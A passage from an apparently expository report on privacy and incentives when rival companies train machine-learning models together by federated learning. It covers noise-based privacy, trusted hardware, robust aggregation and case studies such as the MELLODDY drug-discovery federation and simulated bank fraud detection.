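Each company knows the noise it added, so the privacy loss is higher against a competitor than against an outsider. With ten companies it is 11 percent higher, which hardly matters, but with two it doubles. If $k$ of the $n$ companies pool their knowledge, the loss grows by a factor of $n/(n-k)$, or about 1.43 for three out of ten. To compensate, each company can add noise with variance $\sigma^2/(n-k)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance needed. With two companies, each then has to add all the noise it needs by itself.

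Whether the model remains useful is a harder question. The calculation for ten companies in a large network put the noise on a typical parameter at about 800 times the signal. Experiments show the same dependence on the number of clients:

- *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2017), an early test of noise that hides a whole client, reached 78 percent accuracy with 100 clients and 92 percent with 1,000. It came close to the result without noise only with 10,000.
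- *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) had 10, 100 or 1,000 clients train a model that orders search results, always with $\varepsilon = 4.5$. The model performed poorly with 10 clients, while with 100 or more the noise had little or no effect.
- *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (2024), a benchmark of cross-silo training, found the largest losses of accuracy on small datasets and where clients' data differed.

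The search experiment probably overstates the problem for record-level noise, because each client contributed only two queries per round and a factory has thousands of records. Under client-level DP, however, a company's larger dataset does not reduce the noise, because the noise is scaled to the maximum length of a whole update, which does not depend on the number of records.

Rangwala and colleagues tested 96 silos and found that accuracy fell a lot at $\varepsilon = 0.99$ but almost not at all at about $\varepsilon = 10$. The formal guarantee at that level is weak, but the noise may still weaken a real attack, as it did in the soybean challenge. Brunner and Montuoro consider noise very relevant to their attack but did not test it, so it is unknown how much noise would hide a new product from C2 in their setting.

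Liu and colleagues observe that under client-level DP, only what a client sends needs noise. C1 could therefore recover some accuracy by training the noisy joint model further on its own logs without adding noise, as long as the improved version stays with C1. This helps with faults that C1 has seen often, but it cannot teach the model a rare fault that only C2 has seen.

### Noise aimed at one secret

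Hiding C1's entire dataset may be more than C1 needs, if its real concern is that C2 could tell a defect rate of 3 percent from one of 4 percent. Distribution privacy is a guarantee for secrets like this. Where ordinary DP compares two datasets, it compares two distributions $P$ and $P'$ from which the dataset may come. For each pair that the owner wants to keep indistinguishable, and every set $S$ of results, the procedure $A$ must satisfy

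$$\Pr_{D \sim P}[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr_{D \sim P'}[A(D) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with $P$ and $P'$ exchanged. C1 could choose pairs that differ in their defect rate by one percentage point.

In *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022), an attacker tried to tell whether 45 or 55 percent of the people in a sample of 100 had a certain income level. Given the published statistics, it was right 75 percent of the time. With this kind of noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it was right about half the time, no better than chance. Group DP, which protects many records together, gave the strongest defence. Success against this attack does not guarantee success against others.

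The noise protected a few published statistics about data in one place. A federated network releases millions of numbers in every round, and the experiment does not show how much accuracy the network would lose under the same guarantee. C1 also has to specify its secret in advance, and noise that hides the defect rate may not hide a change of steel supplier.

Other defences make the model unlearn a particular property or train it against a simulated attacker. According to *QuanText* (2026), existing work on such defences mainly deals with classifiers. Zhang and colleagues add that methods that train a filter against an attacker offer no worst-case guarantee. An attacker who differs from the simulated one may still succeed.

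### Training where no partner can look

C2 gets its best evidence by comparing one round's model with the next. If all the training runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), C2 doesn't need to receive those intermediate models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes Google's keyboard system, which already releases results only at the points specified in its published code. A program for rival companies could release only the final model.

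C2 would then have only the finished model and no update of its own from the last round to subtract. The program could also draw the noise itself, once for everyone, so that no company knows part of it. Researchers have shown for some simple models that the same noise gives a stronger DP guarantee against someone who sees only the final result, but it is unclear whether this extends to neural networks.

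The location of the TEE matters more when the clients are competitors than when they are phones. Intel's OpenFL can run the training in TEEs on the clients' own machines, which protects the model from being copied and lets the server check that each client ran the agreed program. But the attacker then owns the machine that holds the secret. C2 has engineers, physical access and plenty of time, and the Georgia Tech attack showed how cheaply someone with physical access can read server memory.

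A TEE at S avoids this problem because C2 cannot touch the hardware. S can touch it but has no interest in C1's production plans, although one of its employees might sell them. The companies would have to send S either encrypted records or encrypted updates. Updates are safer if the TEE fails, but a company can compute an update only if it has the current model. To hide the intermediate models from C2, the companies must therefore either send their records to S or put a TEE in C2's factory.

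A TEE at S is probably the strongest practical option against a curious partner, but the evidence for it comes from phones. Google measured its system's effect on accuracy and privacy for keyboard users, and no competitor took part. Model size should not be an obstacle, since Google has trained larger networks this way than those in Brunner and Montuoro's experiments.

### Giving the partners less of the model

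The companies could share some of the network's layers and keep the rest private. For example, in MELLODDY, a federation of drug companies, each partner kept its output layers private. If C1 keeps its last layers private, C2 cannot inspect the part of C1's network that turns general features of the readings into predictions about C1's components.

The only evidence about company secrets is indirect. In Brunner and Montuoro's test on a single network, when the labels changed, two of the three signals, the weights and the internal representations, reacted less in the early layers than in the later ones. Sharing only the early layers should therefore hide part of a change in C1's defect rate, but the gradients, often their most sensitive signal, may still reveal it. They did not test the attack with an attacker who had only part of the network.

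Melis and colleagues found that early layers can also reveal things unrelated to the task, so C2 might still see signs of a new material in the shared layers.

Rangwala and colleagues got client-level DP to work only by sharing a tiny final layer. Raising its size from 66 to 258 parameters lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points in two tests on images with unequal groups of silos. A company that relies on DP noise therefore has a reason to share only the last layer, while one that relies on partial sharing has a reason to keep that layer private, because a change in labels shows most there.

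S could instead keep the whole model, and each manufacturer would send S its process readings and get back a prediction. Companies seem open to this. Several people interviewed by Kuo and colleagues were interested in more flexible ways to own a model, though they brought up the idea in connection with private predictions and distributed training.

A prediction service hides the weights and gradients from C2, but C2 could still look for clues by sending the same test records to each new version and comparing the confidence scores. S could make this harder by returning only "faulty" or "sound". That might help, but no experiment shows how much.

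Zhang and colleagues needed only a model's predictions to infer how a partner's customers divided into groups. Limiting the number of queries would not have stopped them, because the attack's accuracy on a dataset of Amazon products hardly depended on how many they made. The type of model mattered more. On census data with an artificial attribute, the attack averaged 84.5 percent accuracy against logistic regression and 71.3 percent against small neural networks. Attackers can often also use a model's predictions to build a close copy of it.

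Unlike sharing the model, a prediction service also requires C1 to send S its live readings, so S learns how many components C1 makes and when. Encryption or a TEE could hide the readings but would slow the predictions somewhat, which is a problem when a machine must stop before it ruins a component.

### Fewer or later releases

C2 can compare each model that S releases with earlier ones. If S released a model once a year instead of every round, C2 could no longer tell in which week C1 began making something new. It could still tell that something had changed, perhaps more easily, because the model would have trained on the new data for many rounds.

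Two versions of a model can be enough to reveal information about a competitor's data. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a model with one partner and then receives a new version after another company joins. In 63 to 86 percent of cases, the attacker correctly guessed whether most of the newcomer's records were of men or of women by comparing the two versions' predictions. The company that joins last is therefore more exposed than those already taking part. S could reduce this risk by admitting several newcomers at once.

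Ordinary federated learning cannot withhold the model from clients for long, because they need it for training. The companies could instead train separately and merge their models once, so that C2 sees a single average with no history of earlier ones. If there are only two companies, C2 can still calculate C1's model from that average, but it cannot tell when C1's production changed.

Delaying a model's release protects only secrets that lose their value over time. If C1 announces its new component in June, a model released in July can't reveal the launch early. A defect rate has no date after which it stops being sensitive, and holding a model back for months makes it less useful to everybody. No published study of attacks on company secrets seems to measure how much a delay helps.

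### Hidden updates and sabotage

A curious C2 follows the protocol, but a hostile C2 might send false updates to make the shared model worse for C1. Hiding updates makes this harder to catch. Suppose five companies send changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −5 for one parameter. A server that sees each change could flag the last one as an outlier. With secure aggregation, it sees only the total, −4.2, and the average becomes −0.84. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021), a survey, explains that the random masks that protect the updates also prevent the server from looking for outliers.

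Cross-silo researchers often assume that clients train honestly because they want a good model. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* also assumes honest training, but expects selfish clients to cheat when the group scores contributions, by inflating their own score or undermining those of others. Honest training is less plausible when rivals make different products. For example, if only C1 makes ceramic discs, C2 loses nothing by spoiling the model's predictions for them.

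Robust aggregation limits such damage by replacing the average with a calculation that a few extreme updates cannot shift far. The simplest version takes the median for each parameter, which is 0.2 in the example. Another method, Krum, compares whole updates. If the server expects at most $f$ saboteurs among $n$ clients, it gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

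where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. The server then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Methods such as taking the median assume that honest clients resemble one another. Brunner and Montuoro note that a sudden change in a company's data looks like accidental sabotage. Suppose nine companies send the value 0.2 and C1, which has just begun making ceramic discs, sends 0.9. The average would be 0.27, while the median stays at 0.2. The median therefore hides C1's new product from its rivals, but the joint model learns nothing about ceramic.

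Brunner and Montuoro also see a legal problem. In an industrial project the clients must get comparable outcomes, and the contract may require this. C1 has contributed its data and its share of the costs, yet the server has discarded its updates just when C1 most needed the model to adapt. Robust aggregation also slows training.

Krum creates a further privacy risk. It adopts a single update, so every client receives one company's contribution unmixed with the others. C2 may not know whose update it is, but it has the information that averaging was supposed to blur.

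Updates can stay hidden and still be checked, to some extent. Clipping limits the damage, so with a bound of 0.3, the change of −5 becomes −0.3 and the average becomes 0.1. The server cannot see whether a client has clipped a masked update, so the client has to prove it, for instance with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it. Making such proofs efficient enough for large networks is still a research problem. A TEE could instead unmask the updates, look for outliers and release only the result.

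A client can pass all these checks and still sabotage the model by running the agreed program on false labels. If C2 marks working components as faulty, its update still has a normal length and comes from the agreed program.

### What S can offer C1

Suppose first that C1 and C2 are the only customers who want to take part. Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption would stop S's staff from seeing C1's individual updates, but C2 could still calculate C1's model after every round and look for changes in production. Record-level noise would not hide the start of full production, and client-level noise would keep C1 and C2 from gaining much by training together.

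Robust aggregation does not work for two companies. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one saboteur, and the median of two numbers is their average. If the two updates differ sharply, S cannot tell from the numbers which company has made a mistake, launched a product or cheated.

Limiting C2's access to the model protects C1 better. If S trains the model in a TEE on its own premises and releases only the final version, C2 doesn't get the round-by-round record that Brunner and Montuoro's attack needs. C2 can still train a model only on its own data and compare it with the joint one. If the joint model is much better at recognising a fault that C2 rarely sees, C2 can conclude that C1 sees it often. Each company could keep its last layers private, which would obscure the defect rate somewhat but might reduce the benefit of working together.

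With eight more customers, some of them outside the brake trade, S could reasonably combine several protections. The TEE could check updates for sabotage and add moderate noise, while S could cancel rounds with a missing participant and publish one model a year. C2 would then see a noisy mixture of nine companies' contributions with no dates attached. It could no longer calculate C1's model, and would need outside knowledge to connect a change with C1.

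C1 would remain exposed in two ways. S supplies the system that inspects finished components, so if that system sends results back, S learns C1's defect rate without an attack, and only a contract and S's own security protect that information. C2 can also compare this year's model with last year's. If the new version recognises cracks in ceramic and the old one didn't, and C1 is the only partner known to have bought a ceramic furnace, C2 can infer that C1 has been making ceramic components.

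## Drug companies and banks that train with their rivals

In 2019, ten drug companies faced much the same decision as the hypothetical brake manufacturers C1 and C2. They compete to discover medicines, but each agreed to train part of a neural network with the other nine. Their project, MELLODDY, also included universities and technology companies and ran until 2022. Several federations of drug companies have followed it. Banks have begun to test federated learning against payment fraud, a problem that gives rivals more reason to help each other.

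### What the drug companies shared

To find new drugs, chemists test many compounds in laboratory experiments called assays. One assay might measure how strongly a compound blocks a certain protein, another how quickly the body breaks it down. Testing is expensive, so companies train models to predict the results from a compound's structure. In MELLODDY, the companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds in more than 40,000 assays, according to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). Only about 100 million of these measurements came from the assays that the companies wanted to predict. Most of the others came from rough screening at a single dose and served as extra training data.

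*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform. The companies treated the data as trade secrets because patents did not yet protect most of it.

The network had two parts, a trunk and a head. Its input was a compound's fingerprint, a list of about 32,000 zeros and ones that record which small structures the compound contains. The trunk turned this list into a shorter one useful for many predictions, and the head used that to predict the result of each assay. All ten companies trained the trunk together, but each trained its own head and never sent it anywhere.

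Sharing the heads would have been difficult even if the companies had not been rivals. As Simm, Humbeck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, two assays on the same protein seldom give matching numbers unless the laboratories run them in nearly the same way. To match their assays, the companies would have had to tell each other which proteins they were working on and how they tested them. Instead, each company removed the names from its assays before training and kept to itself the list of which column of numbers belonged to which assay.

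In every round, each company computed one gradient from one batch of its data and sent the part that concerned the trunk. A typical run had about 20 passes over the data in 50 or 80 batches each, which makes 1,000 to 1,600 rounds. This is FedSGD, the variant in which a single update reveals most, so the companies depended heavily on secure aggregation. Their version differed from the one for phones in two ways:

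- It had no procedure for replacing the masks of a client that dropped out, since all ten companies had to stay connected anyway.
- The companies added a further mask that all of them knew and the server did not. In the toy example, where the changes of A, B and C sum to 140, each could add another 1,000. The server would see 3,140, and the clients would subtract 3,000 when it came back.

The AI company Owkin ran the server, and each drug company kept its data in its own account with a cloud provider. An outside security firm audited the platform, and experts from every drug company reviewed the findings and the code. After that, at least three of the companies had to review any change to the code before it took effect. These checks support the usual honest-but-curious assumption better than a promise would, because a company that could quietly alter the program might make the others' computers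 send more than they had agreed to.

### Whose compounds resemble whose

To find out whether joint training helped, the companies had to keep some compounds out of training and test the model on them. Chemists tend to make compounds in series of close relatives, and a model trained on one member can predict the others easily. A single company can solve this by putting each group of similar compounds entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, but ten companies would have to compare their compounds to do the same.

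Simm and colleagues treat the result of such a comparison as a secret too. If company A learned that company B held hundreds of close relatives of A's most promising compound, A would know that B was probably working on the same drug, even without seeing any of B's structures.

The companies therefore needed a rule that each could apply alone and that would still put the same compound into the same set everywhere. A hash function can do this. It turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Each company writes the compound in a standard notation, adds a password that only the ten know, hashes the result, and uses the number to assign the compound to a set. But closely related compounds get unrelated numbers, so they may still end up in different sets. Simm and colleagues also tried rules that first reduce a compound to its core structure or to a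 coarse version of its fingerprint, so that most related compounds stay together. They worked out a way to group all the compounds under encryption too, but its basic form was likely to be too slow for millions of compounds.

### How much the trunk gave away

Each company received the updated trunk after every round and could search it for rivals' compounds. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the platform, assessed this risk in *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022). They gave their highest severity rating to someone learning that a company has a particular compound, because that could show which drugs the company is working on. They also assumed that an attacker could turn a fingerprint back into the compound, which earlier research had done with reasonable accuracy.

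An attacker with a single company's update could tell with more than 90 percent accuracy whether the company used a given compound to compute it. This is partly because the gradient for a small structure is zero unless some compound in the batch contains that structure. The same effect reveals the words a person types on a phone.

Secure aggregation hid the individual updates, so a curious company could tell that one of the ten had used a compound but not which one, unless a company joined or left between rounds. Oldenhof and colleagues propose the legal remedy of letting companies join or leave only in groups.

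Differential privacy would have prevented this too, but Pejo and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy more than the companies could tolerate. They had more success with measures that carry no formal guarantee. Applying a threshold to the model's parameters, for example, greatly reduced the leak and did little harm to the predictions.

The analysis does not cover everything a drug company might want to hide. Pejo and colleagues tested only membership inference and argued that if it fails, more ambitious attacks will probably fail too. That is reasonable for attacks that reconstruct compounds, but not for attacks that infer facts about a whole company. They gave their highest severity rating to a rival learning which unpublished proteins a company is studying, but did not test for it. Learning this should be harder than in a federation of two, though this is untested, because each company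 kept its head private and the trunk mixed data from ten companies.

They also did not consider outsiders. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) tested what an outsider could learn about the training data from a published model's predictions alone. It found significant leaks in every dataset and type of network tested. Molecules from the rarer class, which are often the valuable ones, were the most exposed. Rivals who train a model together therefore risk exposing their data if they publish it.

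### What each company gained

All ten companies got better models, but the size of the gain depends on which of MELLODDY's three measures one uses.

The first, AUC-PR, is for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a compound is active. Precision is the share of the compounds a model picks that are active, and recall is the share of all active compounds that it picks. AUC-PR is roughly the model's average precision as it picks more compounds and its recall rises, and a perfect model scores 1. The second, $R^2$, is for predicted numbers and is the share of the variation in the measured values that the model accounts for, so a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

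Scores differ a lot between assays, so the companies reported how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the joint model covered:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{s_{\text{joint}} - s_{\text{alone}}}{1 - s_{\text{alone}}}$$

The typical improvement was 4 percent for AUC-PR and 2 percent for $R^2$, measured as a share of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score of 1. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026), a review, the companies' own models already had an AUC-PR of 0.6 to 0.8 and an $R^2$ of 0.3 to 0.4. At those levels, the typical gain is only about 0.01. An AUC-PR of 0.7 would rise to 0.712, and an $R^2$ of 0.35 would rise to 0.363.

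The third measure, conformal efficiency, is the share of compounds for which a model gives a usable answer. Conformal prediction compares a new compound with compounds whose results are known, and lists every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen level of confidence. Chemists can use a list that contains only "active" or only "inactive", but a list that contains both is inconclusive. The measure needs no laboratory result, so a company can calculate it for compounds that nobody has tested.

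*Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* reports an interim median gain of 5.5 percent. Oldenhof and colleagues put the final figure at 10 percent, and the 2026 review puts it at 12 percent. In the 2023 blog post *Paper comment*, a chemist who once worked under the project's leader translates the interim figure into 55,000 more compounds per million with a usable prediction. The chemist also points out that most of the new predictions were that a compound is inactive, which saves some laboratory work but doesn't identify a potential drug.

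The gains were clearly larger for pharmacokinetics (how the body takes up, spreads and removes a compound) and for safety tests. A plausible reason is that all the companies measure much the same things in these areas. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, by the person who led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY, attributes the largest gains to this overlap rather than to the amount of data. Apheris sells federated learning to drug companies, so the author has an interest in this conclusion, but the results paper also found that adding more data brought smaller and smaller gains.

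### Was it worth the effort?

NVIDIA, a project partner, put the budget at $20 million over three years, or about $2 million per drug company, with part of the money coming from public funds. Pejo and colleagues put the average cost of bringing one drug to market at 1.9 billion euros, so a company would recover its share if the models cut the cost of one drug by about 0.1%. Computing was a small part of the budget. In the third year, the platform ran 219 training and testing jobs for $1.19 million, or about $5,400 each.

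This comparison is generous in making the project look like a bargain. The tests used compounds that the companies had already measured, and a slightly better score on those need not produce a better drug. Each company could also have spent its $2 million on new measurements in the assays where its models were weakest. Ola Engkvist, a chemist at AstraZeneca who took part, now leans toward new measurements. He says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) that it may be better for companies "to get together to generate data" and publish it. AstraZeneca has joined a project that does this.

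MELLODDY was well worth doing as an experiment because nobody knew whether ten rivals could train together at this scale, and its results show where a successor should concentrate. The gain in predicting whether a compound blocks a protein that one company is targeting was probably too small to justify three years of legal and technical work. The case for joint training is much stronger for pharmacokinetics and safety, where the gain was larger and a rival's improvement does less harm.

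The benefits were also uneven. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies that put in a lot of data "didn't get much out", while those that put in little got more. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, a 2026 review, stresses that even the large contributors benefited. Both can be right, since large contributors may have gained something, but less than small ones. Secure aggregation made the complaint hard to settle because it hid what each company had contributed.

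### TuneLab, FAITE and other successors

The US drug maker Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in 2025. According to Amsen, Lilly lets other companies use some of its prediction models, and in return they let Lilly train these models on their data by federated learning. The models initially predict a drug's pharmacokinetics and toxicity, or whether a factory could make it. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50. It interviews applicants about how rigorous their science is, partly to avoid the imbalance that MELLODDY's members complained of.

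In MELLODDY the coordinator was a technology company with no drugs to protect. TuneLab's organiser, Lilly, is a drug company that chooses the members and improves its own models with their data. A small company may still find joining worthwhile, because it gets models it could not have trained alone. But it should ask whether Lilly or anyone working for Lilly can see its individual updates, since the trial attack on MELLODDY's updates was so accurate. Lilly takes a risk too, because its partners can query models that have learned from its compounds.

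FAITE, short for federated AI therapeutic engineering, is closer to MELLODDY. Five drug companies, including Amgen, are running a pilot to test whether they can train models together on biologics, which are drugs such as antibodies. Amsen does not name a coordinator. If the pilot works, each company could get models trained on all five companies' experiments. The data are harder to combine than MELLODDY's because companies test antibodies under different conditions and record the results in different formats.

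Apheris coordinates a network of five companies that jointly train on more than 960,000 pharmacokinetic and toxicity measurements from 710 assays. Apheris' *ADMET Network* reports that the typical model improved for all five companies and that joint training closed up to 25 percent of the gap, presumably to a perfect score. The 25 percent is a best case, so it is not comparable with MELLODDY's typical 4 percent. The focus on pharmacokinetics and toxicity fits MELLODDY's lesson about where rivals gain most.

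### Banks against fraud

Banks compete for the same customers, but a fraud that works on one bank usually works on the next. A bank whose model has learned to recognise the fraud loses little by sharing what the model learned, and its rivals may avoid large losses. The bank still has some reason to keep a better model to itself, because it can advertise that its accounts are safer, and criminals who fail at well-protected banks may move on to the others. The conflict is much milder than in lending, where a better model of who will repay lets a bank win its rivals' best borrowers.

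*Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) mentions a federated project by Google Cloud and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, to prevent fraud in cross-border payments. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in much more detail. The team included employees of J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada, but they used only computer-generated payments, not real bank data.

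They simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each, of which between 0.50 and 0.60 percent were fraudulent. The program created four kinds of fraud:

- payments from a place far from where the customer should be
- large payments from an account only minutes or hours old
- sudden activity in an account that had been dormant for months
- far more transactions than is normal for that type of account

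No bank saw all four kinds in training. The banks trained a small network with FedAvg, and the researchers scored it with F1, which combines the precision $P$ and the recall $R$ of its fraud alerts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If there are 1,000 frauds and the model flags 1,000 payments, 900 of them correctly, both shares are 0.9 and so is F1.

| Training | Rounds | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 20 | 0.643 |
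| Federated | 20 | 0.903 |
| All data in one place | 20 | 0.925 |
| Federated, without noise | 100 | 0.920 |
| Federated, $\varepsilon = 50$ | 100 | 0.889 |
| Federated, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 100 | 0.879 |
| Federated, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 100 | 0.791 |

The banks scored above 0.94 on some kinds of fraud that were absent from their own training data, which explains most of the gain. The gain therefore depends on how the researchers divided the fraud among the banks. Real banks see at least a little of most kinds, so a bank that trains alone should score above 0.643 and federated learning should add less. Real fraudsters also change their methods once a bank starts to catch them, but the invented ones did not. Roth and colleagues acknowledge both points and want to test the system on real payments before anyone relies on it.

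The noise did less damage here than in many small federations because each bank had many records and the network was small. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the joint model still clearly beat the models the banks trained alone without noise. However, the privacy guarantee covers each payment individually, not all the payments of a customer who makes fifty a month, or the bank's overall fraud rate.

All five simulated banks were honest. Roth and colleagues suggest using secure aggregation to relax that assumption, but hiding the updates would make it harder to catch a bank that sends false ones.

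### Why a company might hold back

Every member usually receives the same joint model, so a company can free ride by contributing little and still benefit. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* cites a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that, under a naive scheme, free riding can eliminate all the benefit of sharing data. Karimireddy and colleagues propose making the accuracy of the model each participant receives depend on what it contributed.

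Companies have more reason to withhold data when they train with a rival, because the withheld data can still improve their own model without improving the rival's. Huang, Ke and Liu describe this incentive in *Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2023). Suppose a lender has 10,000 records. It trains the joint model on only 1,000 of them, then trains its own copy further on all 10,000. Its rival gets the joint model but no benefit from the other 9,000 records. If both lenders do this, the joint model is poor, and each again relies mainly on its own data.

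One study compared two companies that train together and compete for the same customers with two that train together but sell in separate markets. Competition always lowered profits. Its effect on the joint model depended on the burden of contributing data, including the privacy risk. When the burden was high, the competitors contributed less data and the model got worse. When it was low, they contributed more, because each needed a good service to survive in the market. Sharing some of the service's revenue can fix the problem when the burden is high, because each company then earns something when the other does well.

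Companies can also send false contributions, but MELLODDY's researchers did not expect this. They cite an earlier result that tampering with the training data lowers a company's own accuracy more than its rivals'. If so, sabotage would not help even a company that only wants to be ahead. The argument is weaker where only the rival needs the predictions, as with C1's ceramic discs.

A company may refuse to take part even when everyone is honest. *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* shows this with a model of two companies that sell a service based on their predictions, such as a diagnostic test. Company I is already in the market and company E enters it. The paper assumes that:

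- the companies train together only if both agree, and then both get the same model, trained on all their data
- each customer buys at most once and does not wait for a better offer
- both companies know how good their models would be with and without joint training, and how customers' tastes are distributed

Customers sit on a line from 0 to 1, with I at one end and E at the other, and they prefer the company that is closer to them in taste. With all weights set to 1, a customer at point $\phi$ gains

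$$q_I - \phi - p_I \quad \text{from I} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_E - (1-\phi) - p_E \quad \text{from E}$$

where $q$ is the quality of a service and $p$ its price.

In a simple case, nobody has bought yet, tastes are spread evenly, the service costs nothing to provide and every customer buys from one of the two. Company I's quality is 2.6 and company E's is 2.3. If each sets its best price given the other's, I charges 1.10 and wins 55 percent of the customers, while E charges 0.90 and wins 45 percent. With the total number of customers set to 1, their profits are 0.605 and 0.405. Joint training would raise both qualities to 2.8. With no quality advantage, each company would charge 1 and earn 0.5. Company I refuses because its profit would fall by 17 percent.

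The paper proves that rivals can choose not to train together even when joint training would improve both models. In its simulations with ordinary photographs, two companies trained together when doing so raised their accuracy from around 60 to 70 percent. With images of skin disease, joint training would have raised accuracy only from about 76 to 80 percent, and the companies trained separately. These thresholds are not reliable guides, because the simulation treats 80 percent accuracy as a quality of 0.8, and patients might value the last few points of a medical test's accuracy far more than that.

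The largest drug companies joined MELLODDY, although by this logic a gain as small as the one it produced should have kept them out. The small gain probably didn't deter them because they sell medicines rather than predictions. A medicine reaches the market ten years after the predictions, if at all, so a rival with a slightly better model of how the liver breaks down a compound takes few customers from them.

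### What competition law allows

Competition law still applies to rivals that use federated learning, and what they learn about each other matters, not only whether they exchange files. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply this to exchanges of commercially sensitive information, such as planned prices or production, even when a third party passes the information on. Information that is old, public or too aggregated to reveal a single company is much less of a problem. In the United States, courts usually weigh an exchange's harm to competition against its benefits.

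A US case about rents resembles the situation of companies that share a model. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave its software confidential leasing data and that the software then recommended rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any confidential data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old.

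A model that detects fraud or predicts toxicity has little to do with prices, so companies can defend it more easily than a joint model of loan rates or demand. They would still need to check whether it reveals information such as production volumes. If the largest companies in a market train together and turn away a small competitor that needs the model to keep up, the exclusion may also harm competition.
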